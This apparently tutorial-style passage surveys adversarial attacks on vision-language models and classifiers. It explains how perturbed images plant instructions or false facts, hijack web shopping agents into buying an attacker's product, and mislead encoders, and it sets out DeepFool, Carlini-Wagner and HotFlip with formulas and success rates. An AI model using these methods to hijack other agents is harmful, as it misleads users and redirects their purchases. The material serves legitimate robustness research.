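The columns use different tests of success. For the fixed sentence, the researchers used 1,000 instructions that were not part of the attack, and the output had to match the sentence exactly. For the email command, the output had to be a valid command containing the user's message. For the false fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the researchers judged the answers to 20 questions by hand, so each answer counts for 5%.

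The false fact needed a different kind of target. It is easy to state in a prompt but hard to capture in a list of example answers, because most questions have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. Bailey and colleagues therefore gave the model the prompt as text, recorded the probabilities it assigned to every possible next token, and searched for an image that produced the same probabilities without the prompt. A prompt shifts these probabilities slightly even when it doesn't change the wording of an answer, so the attacker still has something to match. The resulting image made the model repeat the claim and also apply it to related questions. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. But the attack required large, visible changes to the image, and even with no limit on those changes it succeeded less often than the text prompt, which worked on all 20 questions.

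The exact-match rule can lower the measured success rate considerably. For comparison, Bailey and colleagues ran an attack that searches for words to add to the user's text instead of changing the image, and it scored only 13.5% on the fixed sentence. Most of its outputs contained the sentence followed by extra words, so they would have counted as successes under Schlarmann and Hein's rule, which requires only that the output contain the sentence.

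*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024), by Luo and colleagues, treats this as a problem of transfer across prompts, where an image built for one question has to work on questions the attacker never tried. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model to find out why such images often fail on new questions. When a language model writes a word, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. In InternVL-2.5, an open model, ordinary PGD gradually shifted the weights in some middle layers from the question to the image. The attack still worked on new questions where this shift persisted, and failed where it broke down.

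They then added the shift to the loss as a goal of its own:

L = L_sentence + λ · Σ max(0, r − A_image / A_question)²

A_image and A_question are the average weights on the image tokens and the question tokens, and the sum runs over layers, attention heads and words of the chosen answer. The penalty is zero once the image gets at least r times as much weight as the question, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The attack used a single question per image, and the test used that question, similar ones, and ones unrelated to the picture:

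| Model | Attack | Same question | Similar | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

The new attack also shrinks its step size as it runs, so the attention term may not explain all of the gain. Results for VMA, an earlier attack in the same comparison, help separate the two effects. On Qwen2.5-VL, VMA reached 85.6% with the original question, nearly as high as Attention Hijacking, but only 0.3% with unrelated questions. Better optimisation can therefore account for most of the gain on the original question, but it doesn't seem to help with unrelated ones, where the attention term more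 likely explains the gain.

### Moving the encoder's output

An attacker can also ignore the answer and work on the vectors that the encoder g produces. The loss depends on where those vectors should go:

towards another image X′: minimise ‖g(X + δ) − g(X′)‖²

towards a text t: minimise 1 − cos(g(X + δ), h(t))

away from the original: maximise 1 − cos(g(X + δ), g(X))

The cosine, cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The text version requires a text encoder h trained together with g, as in CLIP, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

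Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, tested the text version on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open encoders that place images, text and sound in one space. They assigned each of 100 photographs a random wrong label and ran 7,500 steps of PGD. In ImageBind, a photograph and its true label have an average cosine similarity of 0.29. The altered photographs reached 0.57 with their false labels at a budget of 1/255, and 0.96 at 16/255. A classifier that picks the nearest label chose the false one for 93% of the photographs at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. It picked the true label for only 67% of the unaltered photographs.

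An altered picture can match a false label far better than a real picture matches its true one. Encoders of this type learn to place a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, but not necessarily very close. This leaves room for an attacker to alter a picture so that the encoder places it much closer to a false label.

The attacker also doesn't need to know how the vectors will be used. Zhang, Jha and colleagues fed the altered vectors to an image generator that they had not used in the attack. At 16/255, a separate classifier gave the false label to 64% of the generated pictures. It gave the true label to only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered vectors, so the generator limits the attack's success rate.

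These results seem to contradict those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues, who tried to match an image's vectors to those of a text instruction and could not, but the targets were different. Zhang, Jha and colleagues aimed at vectors from a text encoder that shares a space with the image encoder. Bagdasaryan and colleagues aimed at the vectors that the language model uses for words, which come from a separate network that was not trained to match the image encoder. Size was also a problem, because ImageBind turns a whole picture into one vector, the same amount of space that the language model uses for a single token. Attacks on the encoder are therefore good at changing what a picture appears to show, but have so far been poor at inserting instructions.

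Attacks on audio can use the same losses and gradients as attacks on images, but the input is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. At 16,000 readings per second, a ten-second clip contains 160,000 values. Many audio encoders first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid of how loud each frequency is at each moment, so the attacker must choose which of the two to alter. Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered the spectrogram for ImageBind and the waveform for AudioCLIP. With a budget of 0.01, they got the models to assign their false labels to 67% of clips on ImageBind and 98% on AudioCLIP, but the two budgets measure different quantities, so comparing these rates reveals little about which encoder is weaker. Someone who alters a spectrogram must also find a waveform that produces it before they can play the sound, and an exact one may not exist. The L∞ norm is a poor guide to what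 people hear, since a hiss that is obvious in silence can be inaudible under loud music. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got PandaGPT to write chosen text in response to an altered clip, again with no limit on the changes. There is less evidence on audio attacks than on image attacks, as only 9 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated involve audio.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

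More is at stake when the model controls a browser. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) distinguishes between making an agent misperceive an item, such as its colour or price, and giving the agent a new goal, such as putting the item in the shopping cart. Attacks on the encoder are good at causing misperception. Giving the agent a new goal requires control over its output, but that control alone is not enough.

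A typical web agent takes a screenshot, numbers the clickable items, and passes both to the model. The model writes a reply such as "click item 21, because it matches the request". A program extracts the command, looks up item 21 and clicks on it. Suppose an attacker has altered a product photograph so that the model always answers "21". If the shop sorts its products differently on the next visit and item 21 is now a rival's product, the agent buys that one, so the attack fails even though the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

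Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, built an attack around this problem. They generate many versions of a page, with the attacker's picture in different positions and among different neighbours, and let the target change with the page:

minimise over δ: Σ_P L(F(P(X + δ)), c_P)

P(X + δ) is a version of the page containing the altered picture, and c_P is the command that selects the attacker's item on that version. The attack applies the loss only to the words of the reply that the program acts on, which are identified by analysing the agent's code, because the model's explanation of its choice has no effect.

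An attack counted as successful only if the browser carried out the attacker's intended action. Across 2,250 tasks, six models and four agent configurations, the average success rate was 91.9%. The strongest earlier attack reached 17.4% by the same measure. These are worst-case figures, because the attacker had the model's weights and the agent's code while preparing the image. During the test, the attacker controlled only one picture on the page, such as a product thumbnail, and did not know the user's request.

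Controlling only part of the screen is a serious handicap for an attacker. When Bailey and colleagues changed only a square patch in a fixed place, covering 7% of the pixels, the model produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the pixels to get a similar result.

How much a success rate shows about an attack on a shopping agent depends on how often the agent would have picked the attacker's product anyway. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports this baseline for 200 scenarios, each with a cheap item and an expensive one. An agent running on Qwen-VL-Chat chose the expensive item in 4% of cases without an attack, 7% with random noise at 8/255, and 82% with a white-box perturbation of the same size. The rate was 32% with a visible "best deal" label and 45% with a deceptive pop-up.

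*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tests whether an attacker can make an agent prefer one product over others that also satisfy the user's request. Its test shop shows five such products without prices, so the user would have no reason to object if the agent bought the attacker's product. The models tested are recent and include Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. An agent choosing at random would pick the attacker's product 20% of the time, so only a success rate well above that is good evidence that the attack works.

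### Why one model looks harder to fool than another

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, ran three attacks on two shopping agents, with a budget of 16/255 and 630 trials per condition:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | the model's weights | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| PGD | the model's weights | 53.8% | 7.7% |
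| CLIP attack | four public CLIP encoders | 66.9% | 15.5% |
| No attack (failed purchases) | – | 9.8% | 1.7% |

The paper defines success as the purchase of the attacker's product, but every success rate it reports equals 100% minus the rate of correct purchases. These rates therefore include errors that the agent would have made without an attack. They probably also include purchases of products that nobody was promoting, because the CLIP attack only moves the picture's vector away from the original and cannot steer it towards a particular item. The three attacks reduced correct purchases by 42.8, 44.0 and 57.1 percentage points for LLaVA and by 4.8, 6.0 and 13.8 for Qwen2.5-VL, so the gap between the models remains after subtracting the errors made without an attack.

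Surprisingly, the attack with the least access did best on both models. An attacker with the full weights also has the encoder and could attack it too, so the white-box results must be well short of what full access allows. One possible reason is that both white-box attacks stopped as soon as the model was confidently wrong, which may have left the perturbation too fragile to survive being displayed on a web page and captured in a screenshot. The CLIP attack was also closer to grey-box than black-box against LLaVA, because one of the four encoders it used is the type that LLaVA-1.5 uses. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, so the attack had to transfer to that model.

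Qwen2.5-VL's low figures are therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, plain PGD also did badly on it, with 26.8% on the original question, while VMA and Attention Hijacking both exceeded 85%. These experiments measured chosen answers rather than purchases, so the percentages don't apply here. But the results show that PGD can fail on this model when a better white-box attack succeeds.

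Weak attacks are an even bigger problem in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025), which compared the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention, on 500 questions about photographs. At the maximum budget of 255/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 36.0 points, from 87.4% to 51.4%, and Llama's fell by 10.2 points, from 41.6% to 31.4%. The paper suggests that cross-attention and more training data may have made Llama more robust.

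There are several reasons to doubt this. Llama scored about 42% on unaltered images, against the 75.2% that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their setup. A model that starts lower has less accuracy to lose, so the share lost matters too. At 8/255, LLaVA lost 10% of its accuracy and Llama 23%, which reverses the ranking. The attack also used only 5 to 30 steps. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any picture, even a blank one, yet LLaVA still got half the answers right. Some of the questions must be answerable without the image, and the scoring was lenient, but an attack with that much freedom should be able to push the model towards wrong answers. Llama even scored better at 128/255 (37.4%) than at 8/255 (33.0%), although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

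Schlarmann and Hein's results also count against the idea that cross-attention protects a model. OpenFlamingo uses cross-attention, and Dai and colleagues list it as having the same encoder design as LLaVA. Yet 500 steps of a stronger attack, with pixel changes of at most 1/255, reduced its question-answering accuracy to almost zero.

The evidence that the encoder matters is better, because researchers have changed the encoder while keeping the language model the same. In the earlier tests on OpenFlamingo, captions under attack were much better with a hardened encoder. Malik and colleagues compare ordinary and hardened encoders in LLaVA in the same way. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that targeted attacks completely broke LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder at both 4/255 and 16/255, while the paper's own adversarially trained version held up at both. That version was also adversarially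 trained while learning to follow instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the encoder alone. None of these experiments explains the gap between LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which differ in their encoders, language models and training data.

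## Distance to the decision boundary

Most of the attacks described so far fix a budget and test whether the model fails within it. An attacker can also look for the smallest change that makes the model fail. For a classifier, this means finding the nearest point on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its decision changes. If the boundary is straight, a short formula gives the distance. Attacks on deep networks either apply that formula repeatedly or search with an optimiser.

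### A straight boundary

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score

f(x) = w · x + b

and labels x "car" if the score is positive and "bus" if it is negative. The boundary is where f(x) = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r, so it reaches the boundary when w · r = −f(x). The size of w · r is never more than ‖w‖₂ times ‖r‖₂, and it equals that product only if r points along w or directly against it. The shortest distance to the boundary is therefore

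|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

and the perturbation that covers it is r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since w has length 5, the distance to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4. The perturbation (−2.4, −3.2) moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

Under an L∞ budget, each coordinate may change by up to ε. The score can then fall by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the L∞ distance to the boundary is 20/7, or about 2.86. In general, this distance is the score divided by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The nearest point by this measure is (1/7, 8/7). Its straight-line distance is 4.04, slightly more than that of (0.6, 0.8), but neither coordinate has moved by more than 2.86. This move is an FGSM step just long enough to reach the boundary.

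### Curved boundaries

A deep network's scores are not linear, but close to any given image its gradient can stand in for w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack on this. With many labels there are many boundaries, one for each rival label whose score could overtake the current one. DeepFool estimates the distance to each:

distance to label k ≈ |Z_k − Z_current| / ‖∇(Z_k − Z_current)‖₂

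Here Z is a label's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The attack moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the scores and gradients there, and repeats until the label changes.

A circular boundary shows how the repetition works. Let f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, whose boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and start from (3, 4) again. The nearest boundary point is still (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 4. The score at the start is 24 and the gradient has length 10, so the first step has length 24/10 = 2.4. The next three are 1.11, 0.41 and 0.08, for a total of 3.997. The search approaches the circle without crossing it. The same often happens with real networks, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2%.

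When the boundary is a circle, every DeepFool step points at the nearest boundary point, but on an irregular boundary the search can end at a point that is close but not the closest, so DeepFool gives an upper limit on the distance. It usually took fewer than three steps. For two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's L₂ length, compared with 3.5% and 4.7% for FGSM. That comparison favors DeepFool because it fitted its perturbation to each image, while FGSM used one perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On smaller images, measured by the L∞ norm, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

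Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the change and the gap between the top scores into a single quantity to minimise:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_other − Z_target, 0)

Z_target is the score of the attacker's target label, and Z_other is the highest score among the other labels. The second term falls to zero when Z_target reaches Z_other, and the constant c sets the weight of that term. In the linear example, moving a distance s towards the boundary gives a total of s² + c(20 − 5s), which is smallest at s = 2.5c. With c = 1, the search stops at s = 2.5, short of the boundary. With c = 1.6 or more, it stops on the boundary, at s = 4. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works.

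"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" bases its loss on the gap between scores because that gap changes steadily as the image changes. On a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target label's score rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on two datasets of small images. The label's probability stays near zero for most of the distance and then rises sharply. A loss based on probability therefore needed a value of about a million for c, the loss's weight relative to the size of the perturbation, to start the search. That value was far too large once the image had begun to change.

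The search is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L₂ attacks, but it finds closer adversarial examples. On ImageNet the average perturbation length was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over the picture would change each pixel value by about a sixth of a brightness step, which is too small for an image file to store. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to whole brightness steps. When rounding weakened the attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

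### The smallest change and the most damage

In the linear example, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 2 can lower the score from 20 only to 6, so the label stays the same. With a budget of 3, they can lower it to −1, which changes the label. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD therefore tests whether it can change each image's label at one budget. A smallest-change attack gives each image's distance to the boundary. These distances give the success rate at every budget, which is the share of images closer to the boundary than that budget.

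Rounding or resizing can push an image that has only just crossed the boundary back over it. Someone who wants the attack to survive a screenshot therefore has good reason to use the whole budget, or to continue Carlini and Wagner's search until the chosen label leads by a set amount κ, which requires replacing the zero in their formula with −κ.

As with captions, causing any wrong label is easier than causing a particular one. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, FGSM and their L∞ attack both needed an average change of about 0.004, or one brightness step, to cause any wrong label. When the target label was chosen at random, FGSM succeeded on only 2% of images, while their attack always succeeded, with an average change of 0.006.

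Targeted attacks on vision-language models at several perturbation budgets give a rough idea of the distance to the decision boundary. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small perturbations, but attacks succeeded more often as the budget grew. The success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at around 2% throughout. Success rates alone cannot show whether its boundaries lie beyond the largest budget or the attack failed to find them.

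### Why natural images lie close to a boundary

The number of pixels partly explains why random changes almost never reach a boundary that an attacker can reach with a faint pattern. Suppose the earlier linear model, with 338,688 weights of size 0.001, gives a photograph a score of 10. The weight vector w has length 0.582, so the boundary is 17.2 away at its nearest point. In a random direction, the boundary is typically about 10,000 away, but no change to a picture of that size can be longer than 582.

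For a linear classifier, even rare errors under random noise imply a nearby decision boundary. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel value changes the classifier's label on 1% of tries, the boundary is 2.33σ away. The noise typically has a length of 582σ, about 250 times that distance. If real boundaries are roughly flat at this scale, a model's boundary can be far away only if the model makes practically no errors under noise.

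The formula for the distance to a linear boundary, |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, does not contain the number of pixels. High dimension explains why the boundary is much closer in the best direction than in a random one, but not why the score is so small compared with the weights. Local linearity, the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues favoured, does not explain this either. The near-linear scores that Carlini and Wagner measured, and the few steps that DeepFool needs, suggest that the route to the boundary is fairly straight, but the boundary of a linear function can still be far away if its slope is small relative to the score.

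In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found good evidence against the suggestion by Szegedy's group that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets that ordinary images rarely hit. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see for an ordinarily trained network. However, 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 in such an image, and the distances exclude sampled directions in which the search left the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, this excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions.

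Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distance much more than the network's design or accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it, even though the number of pixels stayed the same, so dimension alone can't account for the distance.

### One perturbation for most images

A single perturbation that works on most images is evidence that the boundaries near them have something in common. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such perturbations from 10,000 training images. They went through the images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, then projected the sum back into the budget. With a budget of 10/255, the final perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of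 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network.

On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels at an L₂ length of 2,000 (on the 0 to 255 scale), while random noise of the same length changed 10%. Noise would have needed a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. This difference suggests that the boundaries near different photographs lie at related angles, because otherwise no single perturbation could do much better than noise.

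The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction indicates which way the boundary faces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these perturbations for many images and found that most lay close to a small subspace, one with relatively few independent directions. A random vector from a subspace of 100 directions changed 38% of labels, well above 10% but well below 85%, so shared boundary angles are only part of the explanation.

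In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues concluded that the curvature of the decision boundary, not its flatness, causes the vulnerability to universal perturbations. If the boundary bends towards an image along some direction, a sideways move reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find directions along which the boundary bends inwards for most images. Random mixtures of these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. The network was small and old, but the test is strong because the researchers used curvature to predict which random vectors would work.

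Paiton and colleagues found the opposite, that ordinary networks' boundaries bend away from the image on average. The two results are compatible because a boundary can be almost flat in nearly all directions and bend strongly inwards in a few, even if its average curvature is negative. Paiton and colleagues observed both kinds of curvature at every boundary point they examined.

Universal perturbations also push most images into a handful of labels. This suggests that the perturbations themselves contain something the network treats as strong evidence for those labels. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Jetley's group found that the directions that make networks accurate are the same ones that make them vulnerable.

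### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this into a general explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · f(X) ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the budget:

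average of min over δ of y · f(X + δ) ≥ γ, with γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting labels correctly, so if photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, the network will learn them. An attacker can then reverse those patterns with a small change to the photograph.

The main experiment used adversarial examples as training data. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then they stored it under that wrong label. To a person, a picture of a dog now had the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs:

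| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is more convincing, even though its accuracies are lower. Its training data labels every dog "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score worse than chance. Goh showed in a response to the paper that, in the random-label version, traces of visible features can leak into the altered images and account for a little of the accuracy.

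Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, even though the number of pixels had not changed, which is further evidence against dimension as the whole explanation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that non-robust features are useful only to networks trained on labels. They trained encoders by other methods on images reduced to those features. With contrastive learning, which teaches an encoder to match different versions of the same picture, the encoder reached 43% of the accuracy that ordinary CIFAR-10 images give, compared with 79% for images reduced to robust features. The lowest figure for non-robust images among the methods they tried was 31%. They also found that training on the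 supposedly robust images gave little robustness under AutoAttack.

This weakens the claim that the features are a real property of photographs. It has less effect on the explanation of why classifiers fail, since a shortcut that only classifiers learn is enough to make them vulnerable. It also raises doubt about whether that explanation covers vision-language models. CLIP's encoder is easy to attack too, but it learned by contrastive training on images and captions, so evidence from classifiers may not apply to it.

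Some adversarial examples do not use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed examples that a new network learns nothing useful from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Both kinds of example can exist for the same network, so a successful attack alone is not evidence for either explanation.

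Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition inside the network. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap slightly. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal, much as many small pixel changes do in the linear example. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, increasing superposition increased vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. Robust versions of a real image classifier also showed signs of less superposition, but nobody can yet adjust superposition in such a network to test whether reducing it makes the network robust. Gorton and Lewis write that the field has no consensus on the cause.

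### Boundaries of models that write text

A model that writes text makes a decision at every position of its answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, each decision is a classification with one label per token in the vocabulary, and the boundary is a tie between the two leading tokens. The difference between two tokens' scores equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which studies whether vision-language benchmarks really test vision, uses this for yes-or-no questions about pictures:

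margin = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The boundary is at a margin of zero.

The same distance formula then applies. In the earlier example, the model had written "a" and assigned "black" a probability of 0.8 and "red" 0.01, so the margin is ln(0.8/0.01) = 4.38. Suppose the entries of the margin's gradient have an average absolute value of 0.0005 over the 338,688 pixel values. Their absolute values add up to about 169, so the estimated L∞ distance to "red" is 4.38/169 = 0.026, or about 6.6/255.

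A margin alone doesn't determine the distance to the decision boundary. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) points out that multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes every margin but no decision. To show that the boundary is far away, a margin has to be large compared with how fast the scores can change as the input changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives the condition for image classifiers. If a perturbation of length ε can move the list of scores by at most Lε, a margin above √2 · Lε guarantees that the decision stays the same. For large networks, though, any provable L tends to be too large for the guarantee to be much use.

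*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions for multimodal models and found that answers with small margins changed most often across the models and benchmarks tested. The new margin was roughly a · m₀ + b, where m₀ is the old margin, so the boundary moves from zero to −b/a on the old scale. With invented values of a = 0.9 and b = −0.5, every "yes" with an old margin below 0.56 becomes a "no".

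Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early change can alter everything after it. Suppose the perturbation only makes "red" more probable than "black". The model then continues from "a red", after which "bus" has a probability of 0.1, and it may describe a vehicle that is not in the picture.

A model's answer stays the same only if every token in it remains the highest-scoring one at its position. An untargeted attack therefore needs to change only one token, so the answer's distance to the boundary is the smallest of the distances at the separate positions, and a longer answer gives the attacker more positions to try. A targeted attack must make every token of a chosen sentence score highest at once. Its distance is at least as large as the largest of the separate distances, and a longer sentence adds more conditions to meet.

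Even tiny random changes to a model's scores can alter a long answer. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies models in which compressing the weights shifts the scores slightly. For small shifts, the share of tokens that change is about half the average change in the margin times the density of tokens with margins near zero. If that density is 0.05 per unit of margin and the average change is 0.1, then 0.25% of tokens change. In a 200-token answer, the chance of at least one change is about 39% if the changes are independent.

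Rounding differences can also change tokens when a server processes the same question alongside a different set of questions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that training a language model for larger margins reduced these token changes by 35% and the number of answers that diverged by 29%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training did not reduce the largest margin at which a token could still change. An attacker looks for that worst case, so larger average margins would probably offer limited protection.

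### Where the classifier picture stops fitting

Crossing the nearest boundary often leaves the output correct. If "dark" has a probability of 0.15 after "a", its margin behind "black" is only 1.67, and the distance is 2.5/255 on the same assumptions. DeepFool would stop there, although the caption would still be correct. Grouping equivalent tokens helps with short answers. *FLIP* (2026), a paper on adjusting the final layer of vision-language models, defines a margin between two sets of tokens by adding the probabilities within each set, so that "yes" and "Yes" can count as one answer. Grouping whole sentences requires someone to decide which ones have the same meaning.

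*Decision Potential Surface* (2025) formally defines a decision boundary for language models and notes that computing it is impossible in practice, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. The paper proposes an approximation instead.

Researchers set a boundary themselves when they score an attack. *VisInject* (2026), a study of universal attacks on vision-language models, counts an answer as affected if its text similarity to the original answer falls below 0.85. A different threshold would move the boundary. The study separately grades whether the attacker's chosen phrase appeared, and an attack can do well on the first measure but fail on the second.

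Many chatbots also sample the next token at random according to its probability, so there is no distance, even at a tie between two tokens, at which an attack suddenly succeeds. A perturbation instead changes how often each token appears. If "red" has a probability of 0.01, it appears in about one in a hundred answers without any attack. A perturbation that raises this probability to 0.3 does damage even though "black" is still the most likely token.

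For jailbreaks, the relevant decision is whether the model refuses. No single token determines this, so some researchers look for the boundary in the model's internal states. In pixel space, recent work on vision-language models mostly reports margins or success rates at a few perturbation budgets. Paiton and colleagues measured distances in many directions around each image for small classifiers. Doing the same for vision-language models would show whether their boundaries have the same shape, but little such work seems to have been published.

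## Using gradients on text

Unlike a pixel, a word can't change by a small amount. An attacker altering the text instead of the image can still compute a gradient for it, but must then use that gradient to choose between whole tokens.

### From a gradient to a word swap

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It looks up these vectors when it processes text, and everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic, so the backward pass gives a gradient for each embedding just as it does for each pixel. For example, an invented model might have embeddings of only two numbers. At one position in the question, the current word has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −1). The three other available words have embeddings (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1).

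A gradient step of size 0.5 moves the embedding to (0.75, 0.5). No word has that embedding, so nobody can type it. Rounding to the nearest word leads back to the starting word at (1, 0). In this example, the same happens for every step size below two thirds, so a search that rounded after each small step would never move.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to compare complete swaps instead. If g is the gradient, e the current embedding and e_v the embedding of a candidate, then

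estimated change in loss = g · (e_v − e)

| Candidate | e_v − e | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | +1 |

An attacker who wants to lower the loss substitutes the first candidate word, then runs the model forward once to find the actual loss.

One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every possible swap at every position. Even a short text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and testing each one would take a separate forward pass.

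Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news reports character by character and sorts them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about a township's birthday made the classifier label it science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. To make several changes, they kept the ten most promising partly altered texts and recomputed the gradient after each change. Changing up to 10% of the characters made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of texts, counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence.

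Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under those rules, one or two replacements fooled a word-based classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

### Testing many candidates

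The estimate depends only on the slope at the current word. Suppose the true loss for an embedding (x, y) is 0.5x − y − (x − 1)y. Its gradient at (1, 0) is still (0.5, −1), because the last term has zero gradient there. But the actual changes in loss for the three candidates are −0.5, −1.5 and +1. The word at (2, 1) is the best choice, but the estimate ranks it second, so an attacker has to test the top two words to find it. Testing only the top-ranked word achieves a third of the possible reduction in loss.

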